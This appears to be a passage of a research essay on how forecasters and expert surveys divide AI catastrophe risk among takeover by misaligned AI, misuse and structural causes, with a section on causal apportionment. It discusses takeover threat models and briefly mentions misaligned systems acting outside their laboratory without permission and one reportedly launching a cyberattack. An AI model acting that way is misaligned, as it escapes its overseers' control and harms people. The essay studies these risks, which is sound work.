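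His first outcome was that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave this a 20% chance, with 11 percentage points from AI takeover and 9 from other events, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. Takeover therefore accounts for 55% of the risk of this outcome.

He put the second outcome, that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years, at 46%. That total consists of all 22 points of takeover, including cases in which most people survive, the 9 points of other deaths, and 15 points for failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Takeover's share is 22 ÷ 46, or 48%. This is lower than its share of the first outcome because takeover's points only doubled, while those of the other categories rose from 9 to 24.

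Takeover's share falls further, to 38% (15 of 39 points), if the 7 points for later takeovers are left out. Those points have no deadline, whereas the 46% is supposed to cover ten years. Christiano also wrote that AI might speed up technological change so much that something else kills people soon afterwards, and that he would not call such deaths "from AI". Some of the 9 points are deaths of this kind. Leaving them out would raise takeover's share of the first outcome above 55%, and to 100% if all 9 points were of this kind.

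Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. Only the 15% was related to his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that figure. The shares may be a little steadier than the probabilities. In a separate forum comment, he put the risk from misalignment this century at perhaps 20% and total existential risk from AI at around 40%. That makes misalignment's share 50%, close to the 48% above, though the categories and dates differ slightly.

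### What belongs in the total

The forecaster Peter Wildeford avoided the problem of overlap in 2023 by describing seven possible states of the world at the end of 2100, with probabilities that add up to 100%. The likeliest, at 73%, was a world that differs from 2023 about as much as 2023 differed from 1946. A really great future with aligned AI got 5%. The other 22% was for outcomes that are bad in some way:

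- 9% for a world under the control of a rogue AI, with people still alive.
- 1% for human extinction caused by a rogue AI.
- 4% for a worldwide dictatorship that somebody set up by deliberately misusing AI.
- 6% for a future that is good for humans but contains some other moral disaster, such as widespread abuse of digital minds or widespread factory farming.
- 2% for extinction from anything else, including other AI scenarios, nuclear weapons, pandemics and unknown causes.

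Rogue AI has 10 points and dictatorship has 4. Their shares depend on whether the last two items belong in the total.

| What the total includes | Total | Rogue AI's share | Dictatorship's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI and dictatorship only | 14% | 71% | 29% |
| Also the 2% for other extinctions | 16% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Also the 6% for moral disasters, but not the 2% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| All of the bad outcomes | 22% | 45% | 18% |

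If the outcome is extinction or a permanent loss of human control, as in the hundred-futures example, the moral disasters do not count, because people in those futures are doing well. They would count if the outcome were any future that falls badly short on moral grounds. Only part of the 2% involves AI, and Wildeford didn't say how much, so the correct total for the narrower outcome is between 14% and 16%. This uncertainty has a much larger effect when the outcome is extinction alone. Rogue AI then accounts for one percentage point out of at most three, so its share could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

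Wildeford's categories mostly describe outcomes. A rogue AI that began as a would-be dictator's tool would presumably count as rogue AI, even if the dictator's ambition contributed, and a race between companies has no category. He called the forecast very tentative and questioned how seriously anyone should take predictions more than 75 years ahead.

### Numbers that look like a split

Some pairs of probabilities look like a split but do not divide one total. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson, a researcher, put the chance that someone uses AI to seize power in the United States at 10%. He called the number "very made up" and gave roughly the same figure for AI takeover. A coup in one country is a different outcome from a takeover by AI systems, and it might not be permanent, so the two figures do not imply that misuse and misalignment each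 account for half of the risk.

Davidson's 10% is a rough estimate. He thought there was about a 40% chance that a leader would attempt something as egregious as a coup, and about a 40% chance that the attempt would work. Multiplying these gives 16%, which he treated as in the same range as 10%. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because either a company or the executive branch of government could carry out a coup, and the two risks might add up.

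Davidson treats the coup itself as the outcome. Alexander counts a coup only if it permanently curtails human potential. He expects that most successful coups would not, because a dictator who is completely secure in a world of plenty has little reason to be brutal. The two could therefore agree on how likely a coup is and still assign very different amounts of risk to misuse.

*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, comes closer to a real split. It gives 2.6% to misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and perhaps 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If the two groups don't overlap, the total is 10.6% and misalignment's share is 25%, the lowest among these splits. However, the 8% has only a vague time limit and the 2.6% has none. The post uses "p(doom)"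 only for the 2.6%, so its headline number, like Alexander's, leaves out most of the risk.

Broad definitions can increase the shares of the other categories too. In a forum discussion, one commenter gave about 40% to a group that included gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy, and about 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI after countermeasures. The larger figure includes a loss of democracy that people might later reverse.

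In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak guessed that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, the result will be a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and no single event or cause explains the outcome. He also described other families of bad outcomes, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power, but he stated that they are not mutually exclusive and gave no percentages.

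In Barak's example, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the US government to restrict new models, and secret development then sets off an arms race with China that tempts one side to strike first. Misuse plays a part, as does a misaligned system that acts outside its laboratory without permission. A forecaster who had to choose a single cause would leave out most of the explanation. Barak's category preserves it but doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

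### Recent totals without a split

The warnings that drew the most attention in autumn 2026 gave total risk. Evan Hubinger's September estimate, described in the first section, was for extinction within ten years, and he did not divide it by cause. News reports differed on its conditions. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported it as a chance of more than 10%, while Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added "without proper safeguards" and noted that Hubinger considers current risks low. If the figure assumes that safeguards are missing, his overall estimate could be lower.

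Christiano's warning in November covers only takeover, one of the categories in his 2023 split. Wells reports that Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That figure isn't directly comparable with his earlier 15%, which had a different condition. In a comment from the time of the 2023 split, he had already put takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. The three-year deadline is clearly more alarming than anything in the 2023 post, but it doesn't show that takeover's share of the risk has grown, because Christiano may also have become more worried about war, terrorism and dystopia.

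He did tell the Toronto audience that most of them were more likely to die from an "AI accident" than from anything else. That ranks accidents above misuse as a cause of death but doesn't measure the gap. The accidents he has in mind also have structural causes. He told Patel he worries that companies would lose a lot by slowing down at the dangerous moment, partly because somebody could steal their systems or the methods for building them.

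Other totals are equally hard to divide. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who calls any such number a wild guess. Scribner notes that people use "doom" for different outcomes. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told Wilbin in August 2025 that the chance of doom by 2100 was 70% to 80%. He argued mainly that people could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. That suggests a large structural share, but he might still expect many of the catastrophes to involve misalignment.

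A detailed calculation of total risk does not necessarily show how much comes from each cause. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) considers eleven reassuring claims, such as that AGI is not coming soon and that alignment is tractable. Multiplying the probabilities that each one fails gives 42.22%. Giving 60% weight to a much lower estimate from a panel of superforecasters then reduces the result to 17.42%. Every catastrophe in this calculation requires all eleven claims to fail, so none can be attributed to one failure more than another. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI also multiplies probabilities along a chain of conditions. Such a chain can show which assumption a forecaster should examine first, but dividing the total by cause requires a separate branch for each cause.

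### Comparing the splits

The table leaves out Davidson's numbers, which do not share an outcome, and uses the conditional reading of Alexander's 30%. Shares are rounded.

| Forecast | Outcome and horizon | Total | Categories, in percentage points | Shares | Treatment of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 2026 | Permanent loss of human potential, including extinction; no date | 44% | AI that wants to eliminate humanity 20; everything else 24 | 45%, 55% | The second group counts only if the first does not happen |
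| *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* | Extinction or disempowerment; partly "near future" | 10.6% | Misaligned AI 2.6; other uses of AI 8 | 25%, 75% | The second group covers "other ways" |
| Critch, 2024 | Human extinction by 2050 | 85% | Loss of control 35; gradual replacement 50 | 41%, 59% | Cases with both count as loss of control |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | Takeover 11; other causes 9 | 55%, 45% | Deaths caused by a takeover count as takeover |
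| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly damaged future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | Takeover 22; other deaths 9; other failures 15 | 48%, 20%, 33% | Takeover first, then other deaths, then the rest |
| Wildeford, 2023 | Rogue AI or AI-enabled dictatorship by 2100 | 14% | Rogue AI 10; dictatorship 4 | 71%, 29% | Each future has one final state |

Christiano gave both sets of numbers at once, so the gap between his two rows comes entirely from how the outcome is defined. Different definitions could also explain much of the gap between Wildeford and the others. Counting all the bad outcomes on Wildeford's list lowers rogue AI's share from 71% to 45%, which puts him next to Alexander and close to Christiano's second row.

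Alexander's 45% and Christiano's 48% are also close partly by coincidence, because the two define their categories differently. Alexander's second group includes partly misaligned AI that permanently curtails human potential, much of which would count as takeover under Christiano's definition. If such systems accounted for 8 of the 24 points in that group (an illustrative number), moving those points to misalignment would raise its share to 28 of 44, or 64%.

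Other differences would remain even if the forecasters used the same definitions. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives 2.6% to misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, while Alexander gives 20% to AI that wants to eliminate humanity and is past stopping. The first event is broader but gets a much lower probability, so the two disagree about how likely misalignment is to end in disaster. Wildeford and Alexander disagree about the speed of progress. Wildeford thought in 2023 that the world would probably not be transformed even by 2100, while Alexander gives a 75% chance of AGI by 2045. This greatly affects their estimates of total risk, but not necessarily the share they assign to each cause.

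Different definitions don't explain the gap between Critch's and Alexander's totals either. Critch gives an 85% chance of extinction by 2050, while Alexander gives a 44% chance that humanity permanently loses its potential, with no deadline. Extinction by 2050 is only one way for that to happen, so it should be the less likely outcome. A large part of their disagreement is about what happens if AI systems do obey people. Critch expects competition, and a growing minority who accept replacement, to push humans out of the economy. Alexander thinks that if many companies, investors and suppliers share control of AI, they might keep the existing political and economic system and live off the gains.

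## What surveys and expert panels have found

Individual forecasters choose their own outcomes, dates and categories, so their splits are hard to compare. Survey respondents all answer the same question, but in most surveys of AI risk they are not asked to divide one total among causes. Readers can easily mistake the results for such a division.

### The 2026 Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method. Participants gave estimates and reasons anonymously, saw the rest of the panel's answers, and could then revise their own. The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

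For each of the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. This threshold is far lower than extinction or a permanent loss of human control, since a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would meet it.

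Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The table gives the panel's average probability of catastrophe for five of the 24 risks. Figures marked "about" are calculated from rounded numbers.

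| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | about 7 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |

The order of the rows is uncertain. The 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap by about half.

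The percentages in the second column can't be shares of one total, because 18 of the 24 risks received at least 10%, and those alone add up to at least 180%. The column can look like a split because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's own website, lists weapons and cyberattacks under misuse and power centralization under socioeconomic harm. Read that way, the table would give one number for misuse, one for misalignment and two for structural causes.

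The sum is so large partly because the categories overlap. The researchers put a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could result from misuse, misalignment or accident. They say that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The top row of the table therefore contains an unknown mixture of misuse and misalignment.

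In the hundred-futures example, misalignment plays a part in 65 of the 100 catastrophic futures, misuse in 30 and structural causes in 65. Total risk is 10%, but a perfectly informed panel that rated each cause separately would report 6.5%, 3% and 6.5%, which add up to 16%.

The total can be calculated in the example because the overlaps are known. The Delphi panel did not estimate the overlaps, so the total could fall anywhere in a wide range. Suppose one person held all of the panel's average views. If the other catastrophes could happen only in worlds where dangerous capabilities also caused one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 11%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 89%. The researchers warn against inferring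 a high joint probability from their results, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

The rows also come from different groups of experts, because each expert rated the probability of harm only for risks they knew about. The number of raters varied from 34 to 163. The researchers acknowledge that people who specialise in a danger may well worry about it more than others do, so differences between rows may partly reflect who rated them.

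For one question, all the experts saw the whole list and chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, and power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%. Each choice counts equally, so an expert who thinks that weapons account for nearly all of the risk adds as much to the first figure as one who ranks them third.

### What the mitigation scenario measures

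The falls in the last column look like removal effects, which would make them more useful than the levels. Competitive dynamics had the largest proportional fall, at 58%. Misalignment fell by about 47%, dangerous capabilities and weapons by a little less, and power centralization by about 39%. The experts evidently did not treat all structural risks as equally hard to reduce. One of them called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", since the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

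The mitigation scenario, however, changes everything at once instead of removing a single cause. If governments slow the race between companies, developers have more time to find and repair misaligned systems, so some of the 8-point fall in misalignment may be due to less competition. Readers can't tell how much from the panel's answers, and could be badly wrong if they credit all 8 points to alignment research.

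The researchers also described the mitigations only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They suggest that the larger falls could mean that some risks are easier to reduce, that work on them has already begun, or simply that higher starting estimates had more room to fall. Their design cannot distinguish between these explanations. The result for competitive dynamics is also hard to interpret, because an expert who imagines governments and companies making sensible efforts may already be imagining a less intense race.

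### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a true share, but of catastrophic risk from all sources rather than of AI risk. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Respondents gave one probability for such a catastrophe from any source and another for one "directly caused by AI". The institute divided each person's second number by their first.

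The answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances. In the institute's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
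| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |

This share separates AI from the other things that could kill a tenth of humanity, but doesn't divide the AI part any further. Respondents still had to decide which catastrophes to attribute to AI, a problem that affects every split of AI risk. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share treated the other main dangers as separate. Two such people could expect the same wars and epidemics and still report very different percentages, because one counts every event in which AI plays a part and the other counts only those it causes.

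The wording of the question matters. The institute's summary calls the same event "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, a nuclear war starts because AI has exposed one side's submarines. That war is related to AI, but many people would not say AI directly caused it.

LEAP also includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about short-term politics and economics. Superforecasters, experts and members of the public all estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

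Forecasters most often said such an event would come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. This is the closest 2026 result to a ranking of causes by human forecasters, but it can't be turned into a split between misuse and misalignment. A person can order a cyberattack, but a misaligned system can also decide to carry one out, as the Mythos 5 incident in July suggests. The ranking is also for events with 50 deaths and may not hold for much larger ones, since transport accidents can easily kill 50 people but are unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity.

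The LEAP figures give some reason to think the Delphi study's probabilities are too high. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if the smaller event happens at all, there is a 50% chance that it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. The median expert gave a 62% chance that it ever happens, which implies about 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% by 2030 to dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. Part of the gap comes from intangible harms, which only the Delphi study counts, and part from its use of averages, which a few high answers can pull up. But the researchers note that their experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

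### How the 2022 tournament handled joint causes

The institute had already used the death of a tenth of humanity as its threshold for catastrophe in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, a mix of experts and superforecasters, worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert 12%. For extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, the figures were 0.38% and 3%.

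Superforecasters were far less worried than experts about the worst outcomes, but in LEAP they were slightly more confident that AI will do serious damage. The two panels met four years apart and had different members, but the pattern suggests that superforecasters and experts disagree mainly about whether harm from AI would grow until it kills a large part of humanity. The XPT teams debated this question, and sceptics argued that some people live in very remote places, that people would fight back, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt everyone down.

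The tournament also asked about nuclear weapons, and the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Because an AI system might start a nuclear war, the organisers needed a rule for deciding when a catastrophe belongs to the nuclear question. They counted deaths if nuclear weapons were the direct or "proximate" cause, meaning that the event would have been extremely unlikely without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the year before it. Nuclear weapons were not a proximate cause if the catastrophe would have been about as likely had they failed to work.

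This test can assign a catastrophe to more than one cause. If an AI system launches nuclear missiles, the deaths depend on both the system and the missiles. The XPT teams listed nuclear weapons among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so a forecaster could reasonably count the same war in the answers about AI and about nuclear weapons. In *Conditional Trees*, a later study from the institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked about extinction with AI as "a proximate cause", which also leaves room for other causes.

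The one-year limit would matter a great deal if someone applied the test to structural causes. A year is long enough to include a missile launch, but it would exclude most of a fifty-year process in which companies hand over decisions to machines. It might also exclude a race that led a developer to neglect security three years before a theft.

Forecasters in the XPT estimated total risk separately from the risk of each cause. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9.05%. The medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 8%, which is lower than the total, although double counting should make the sum higher. Other causes may account for some of the difference, and the pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament. Medians also need not add up, for a reason explained with the 2020 survey below.

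The discrepancy is worse for extinction. The superforecasters' estimates for separate causes add up to 0.47%, while their stated total is 1%. AI's share is therefore 38% of the stated total but 81% of the sum, so "the superforecasters' share" for AI is ambiguous unless the total used is also given.

Forecasts for 2100 are also hard to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports known outcomes for 38 of 172 questions, and those 38 are all short-term. An expert who did well on them has shown some skill at predicting things like AI benchmark results, but not at predicting what would cause the end of humanity.

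### Whose risk a panel divides

Large disagreements about total risk make it hard to get a single split from a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on 22 people who disagreed about AI and worked together on their differences. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

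Suppose that each group also divided its estimate by cause. Averaging the two totals gives about 10%, but more than 99% of that probability comes from the concerned group, so a split of the averaged total would hardly reflect the sceptics' views. Another method is to work out each person's percentages first and then average those, as LEAP did when it took the median of individual ratios. This gives someone who thinks a catastrophe is nearly impossible as much influence on the split as someone who expects one. Both methods are defensible, but the first divides the panel's combined probability of catastrophe, while the second describes what the typical member thinks a catastrophe would look like if one happened.

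### The 2020 survey that asked for a split

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked the second question directly. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 answers. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and then distribute the probability over five scenarios and a remainder:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.
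- Several AI systems that training has accidentally made influence-seeking take control or kill everyone.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- A war that developments in AI made worse causes the catastrophe.
- Someone intentionally misuses AI, outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

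The third scenario excluded cases in which either of the first two also occurred, so the survey, like Andrew Critch's split, used a priority rule for some overlaps. It had no such rule for a catastrophe that began with misuse and ended in a takeover. The three researchers later listed the overlap between scenarios among the survey's limitations.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "something else". Although the five medians were similar, most people had clear favourites, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. For the single hostile system, a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower and a quarter were 20% or higher. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents were not very confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (certainty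 like that about a fair die).

The first three scenarios are all forms of AI takeover. Their medians add up to somewhere between 30% and 37.5%, yet the median respondent gave the three together 50%. No one made an arithmetical error. The median is the middle answer, and the person in the middle for one scenario may be at the edge for another. Three imaginary respondents are enough to produce the effect:

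| Respondent | Single hostile system | Influence-seeking systems | Easily measured goals | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| B | 5% | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

All three respondents expect a takeover in half of the cases, but each expects a different kind. The medians for the separate kinds add up to only 15%, because only one respondent gives each kind a high probability and the median doesn't reflect that estimate. A similar but smaller effect appeared in the survey.

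The respondents' average answers add up to 100%. On average, they gave 16% to the single hostile system, 16% to the influence-seeking systems and 18% to the easily measured goals, which total 49% when added before rounding. They gave 26% to war and misuse together and 25% to everything else. These averages are probably the best available evidence of how a group of specialists once divided AI risk, with about half going to misalignment.

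That half could be too low, since at least a few of the respondents who explained their "something else" described a variation on one of the takeover scenarios. It also includes risk from structural causes, for which the survey had no separate category. A respondent who thought that competition lies behind nearly every catastrophe had no way to say so. Competition probably plays a part in the third scenario, for example, because it would otherwise be hard to explain why people keep deploying such systems after others have warned them. Some of the 26% for war and misuse must be structural as well, because the war scenario covers conflicts that AI made worse.

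The outcome was also defined broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader noticed that this covers a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI system would have prevented if somebody had built one in time. Clarke and the others had meant to include such cases but agreed that the survey should have been clearer. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them.

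The survey is now more than six years old, and 69% of respondents had already lowered their probability for the single hostile system scenario since entering the field. They did not necessarily find it less plausible, because the shares must add up to 100% and raising one scenario's share means lowering another's.

### Newer surveys

No later survey of human experts seems to have repeated the 2020 question. However, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people expect it to come from rogue AI and overlook slowly accumulating structural harms, such as inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world. Another was more worried about unethical companies than about evil machines. These comments show that some experts would give structural causes or misuse a large share of the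 risk, but a handful of selected quotations can't show how many experts would do so or how large a share they would give.

Kauk's November 2026 survey of 241 language models is the closest successor, though each model had to choose one primary cause. Loss of control received 88% of answers, competitive pressures 10%, organisational failures 1% and malicious use almost none. The human researchers surveyed in 2020 gave war and misuse about a quarter of the probability. This contrast may reflect a real difference in opinion, but the forced choice alone could produce much of it, since a cause that every respondent ranks second would receive no answers.

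The models' near-unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kauk considers it unlikely that their answers were independent, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. When the same question was run five times on a model at a given setting, the model named the same cause every time in 72% of cases.

### Common ground and missing questions

None of the human panels, taken as a group, attributed nearly all of the risk to one cause. In 2020, experts on average assigned about half of the probability to takeover. The 2025 Delphi panel rated weapons and cyberattacks about as dangerous as misalignment, but with wide uncertainty, and it was considering a much milder outcome. Individuals also disagree much more than the group figures suggest, so it is not unusual for a forecaster's split to differ sharply from the average.

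The panels did not ask how often causes combine. They could have asked, for instance, what fraction of catastrophes involving misaligned AI would also require a race between developers. In the hundred-futures example, that fraction is 40 out of 65. A forecaster needs it to convert a list of separate risks into shares of one total.

The surveys also did not ask how much removing a single cause would reduce the risk. LEAP comes closest, with a median expert estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If competition alone explained the difference, ending it would remove 80% of the risk in the rapid scenario. But progress may be slow for other reasons, such as technical obstacles, and a race could continue at the slower pace. To isolate the effect of competition, a survey would have to describe two worlds with equally capable AI and a race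 in only one of them.

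## Catastrophes that need more than one cause

A better survey could measure how often causes combine. But if they combine often, dividing the risk among them may be a mistake in principle, however good the forecaster. Sam Clarke and Whittlestone's objection to asking what proportion of existential risk is structural comes close to this view. Spelled out in full, the argument runs:

- Many AI catastrophes would need several causes at once.
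- When an event needed each of several causes, no fact settles how much each one contributed.
- A share of the risk presupposes such a fact.
- Total AI risk therefore has no true division among causes.

The argument is about catastrophes that needed two or more of the causes. It depends mostly on the claim about contributions, which comes from an older dispute about genes and environment.

### Bricks, mortar and rectangles

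In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) blamed the long quarrel over nature and nurture on a confusion between two problems. The first is telling alternative causes apart. For example, a doctor may ask whether a patient's disorder comes from a single rare gene or from many genes of small effect together with the environment. Only one answer can be right for each patient, so researchers can in principle count how many patients have each cause.

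The other problem is how to divide one result among causes that worked together. Everybody's height comes from both genes and environment, so we can't sort people into two groups by cause and count them. When causes interact, Lewontin argued, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to their contributions to an individual event. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd.

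Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, argued in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) that whether an effect can be divided among its causes depends on how they combine. When two hoses fill a bucket, their contributions add, so if one delivers seven litres and the other three, the first supplies 70% of the water. The length and width of a rectangle combine by multiplication. A field 20 metres long and 5 metres wide has an area of 100 square metres, but no particular number of those square metres comes from the length, because a field with no width has no area.

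Differences in area between fields can be due entirely to length or entirely to width. Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, a textbook figure, illustrates this with two groups of rectangles, one varying only in length and the other only in width. Geneticists had turned to questions of this kind, asking how much of the variation in a population goes with variation in genes. Lewontin complained that they had changed the subject almost without noticing, and that their answers held only for the population they had studied.

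*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the example of chicken strains that develop yellow shanks only when fed yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Each is right about the differences within his own flock, but every yellow-shanked bird needed both the genes and the corn.

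Two forecasters of AI risk can give misalignment very different shares of the total, even if they agree about how each catastrophe would happen, because they take different causes for granted. A forecaster who assumes that every company will race will think the outcome depends on whether a model is misaligned. Another who assumes that every early model will be somewhat misaligned will think it depends on whether the developer takes the time to fix the model.

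Lewontin also warned that the share of a trait's variation associated with genes doesn't show how much an intervention can change the trait. A simple change in the environment may completely alter even a trait whose variation is entirely genetic. Rothman and Greenland's example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability unless the patient follows a special diet. Similarly, even if every AI catastrophe required a misaligned system, slower releases might still prevent most of them.

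### Why causes can add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists had a similar problem, since most diseases have many causes, few of which are sufficient alone. Their earlier definitions described one cause at a time. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman introduced a more general model. His definition, quoted in an *Educational note* on types of causes, allows a cause to act "alone or in conjunction with other causes".

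In this model, a sufficient cause is a complete causal mechanism, meaning a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the disease. Each condition in the set is a component cause. A disease usually has several sufficient causes, and the same component, such as smoking, can belong to more than one of them. Removing any one component stops the mechanism, so every component was necessary for each case the mechanism produced.

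Rothman and Greenland compare this with turning on a light. People think of the switch as the cause because it moves last, but the light also needs electricity, sound wiring and a working bulb. The causes don't have to act at the same time. A head injury that upsets someone's balance can contribute to a broken hip many years later, when they fall on an icy path.

Their numerical example uses invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

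| | Does not drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

If the differences are all causal, people who both smoke and drink would have a rate of 3 instead of 12 without smoking, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 of their cases, or 75%. Without alcohol their rate would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The two percentages add up to 142%.

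In the oral cancer figures from Lee and Wu, the excess comes from cases that needed both habits. Of the 12 cases, 1 would have happened anyway, smoking alone adds 3, and alcohol alone adds 2. The other 6 needed both, so they count twice, once for each habit. The excess can grow with more causes, and Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum has "no upper limit".

People have drawn bad conclusions by overlooking this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that exposures at work cause up to 40% of cancers. Some critics replied by adding up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and found much less than 40% left over for work. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because it assumes that each cancer has a single cause. The 40% figure may still have been too high, but adding up the other percentages couldn't show that. Similarly,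 a forecaster who thinks that 65% of AI risk would vanish without misalignment can't infer that structural causes contribute to at most 35% of it.

The size of such a percentage also depends on how broadly someone defines the cause. Rothman and Greenland recall a well-publicised statement from 1960 that as much as 90% of cancer is environmental. They point out that if "environment" covers everything that isn't genetic, the right figure is 100%, since every case depends partly on environment. Levine makes a similar point about breast cancer, where being over 15 could count as a risk factor responsible for 100% of cases. The share assigned to structural causes can be inflated in the same way. Companies build AI systems because they have incentives to, so a forecaster who counts every incentive as a structural cause will find one behind every catastrophe, without learning which incentives are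 dangerous.

### Removing causes from the hundred futures

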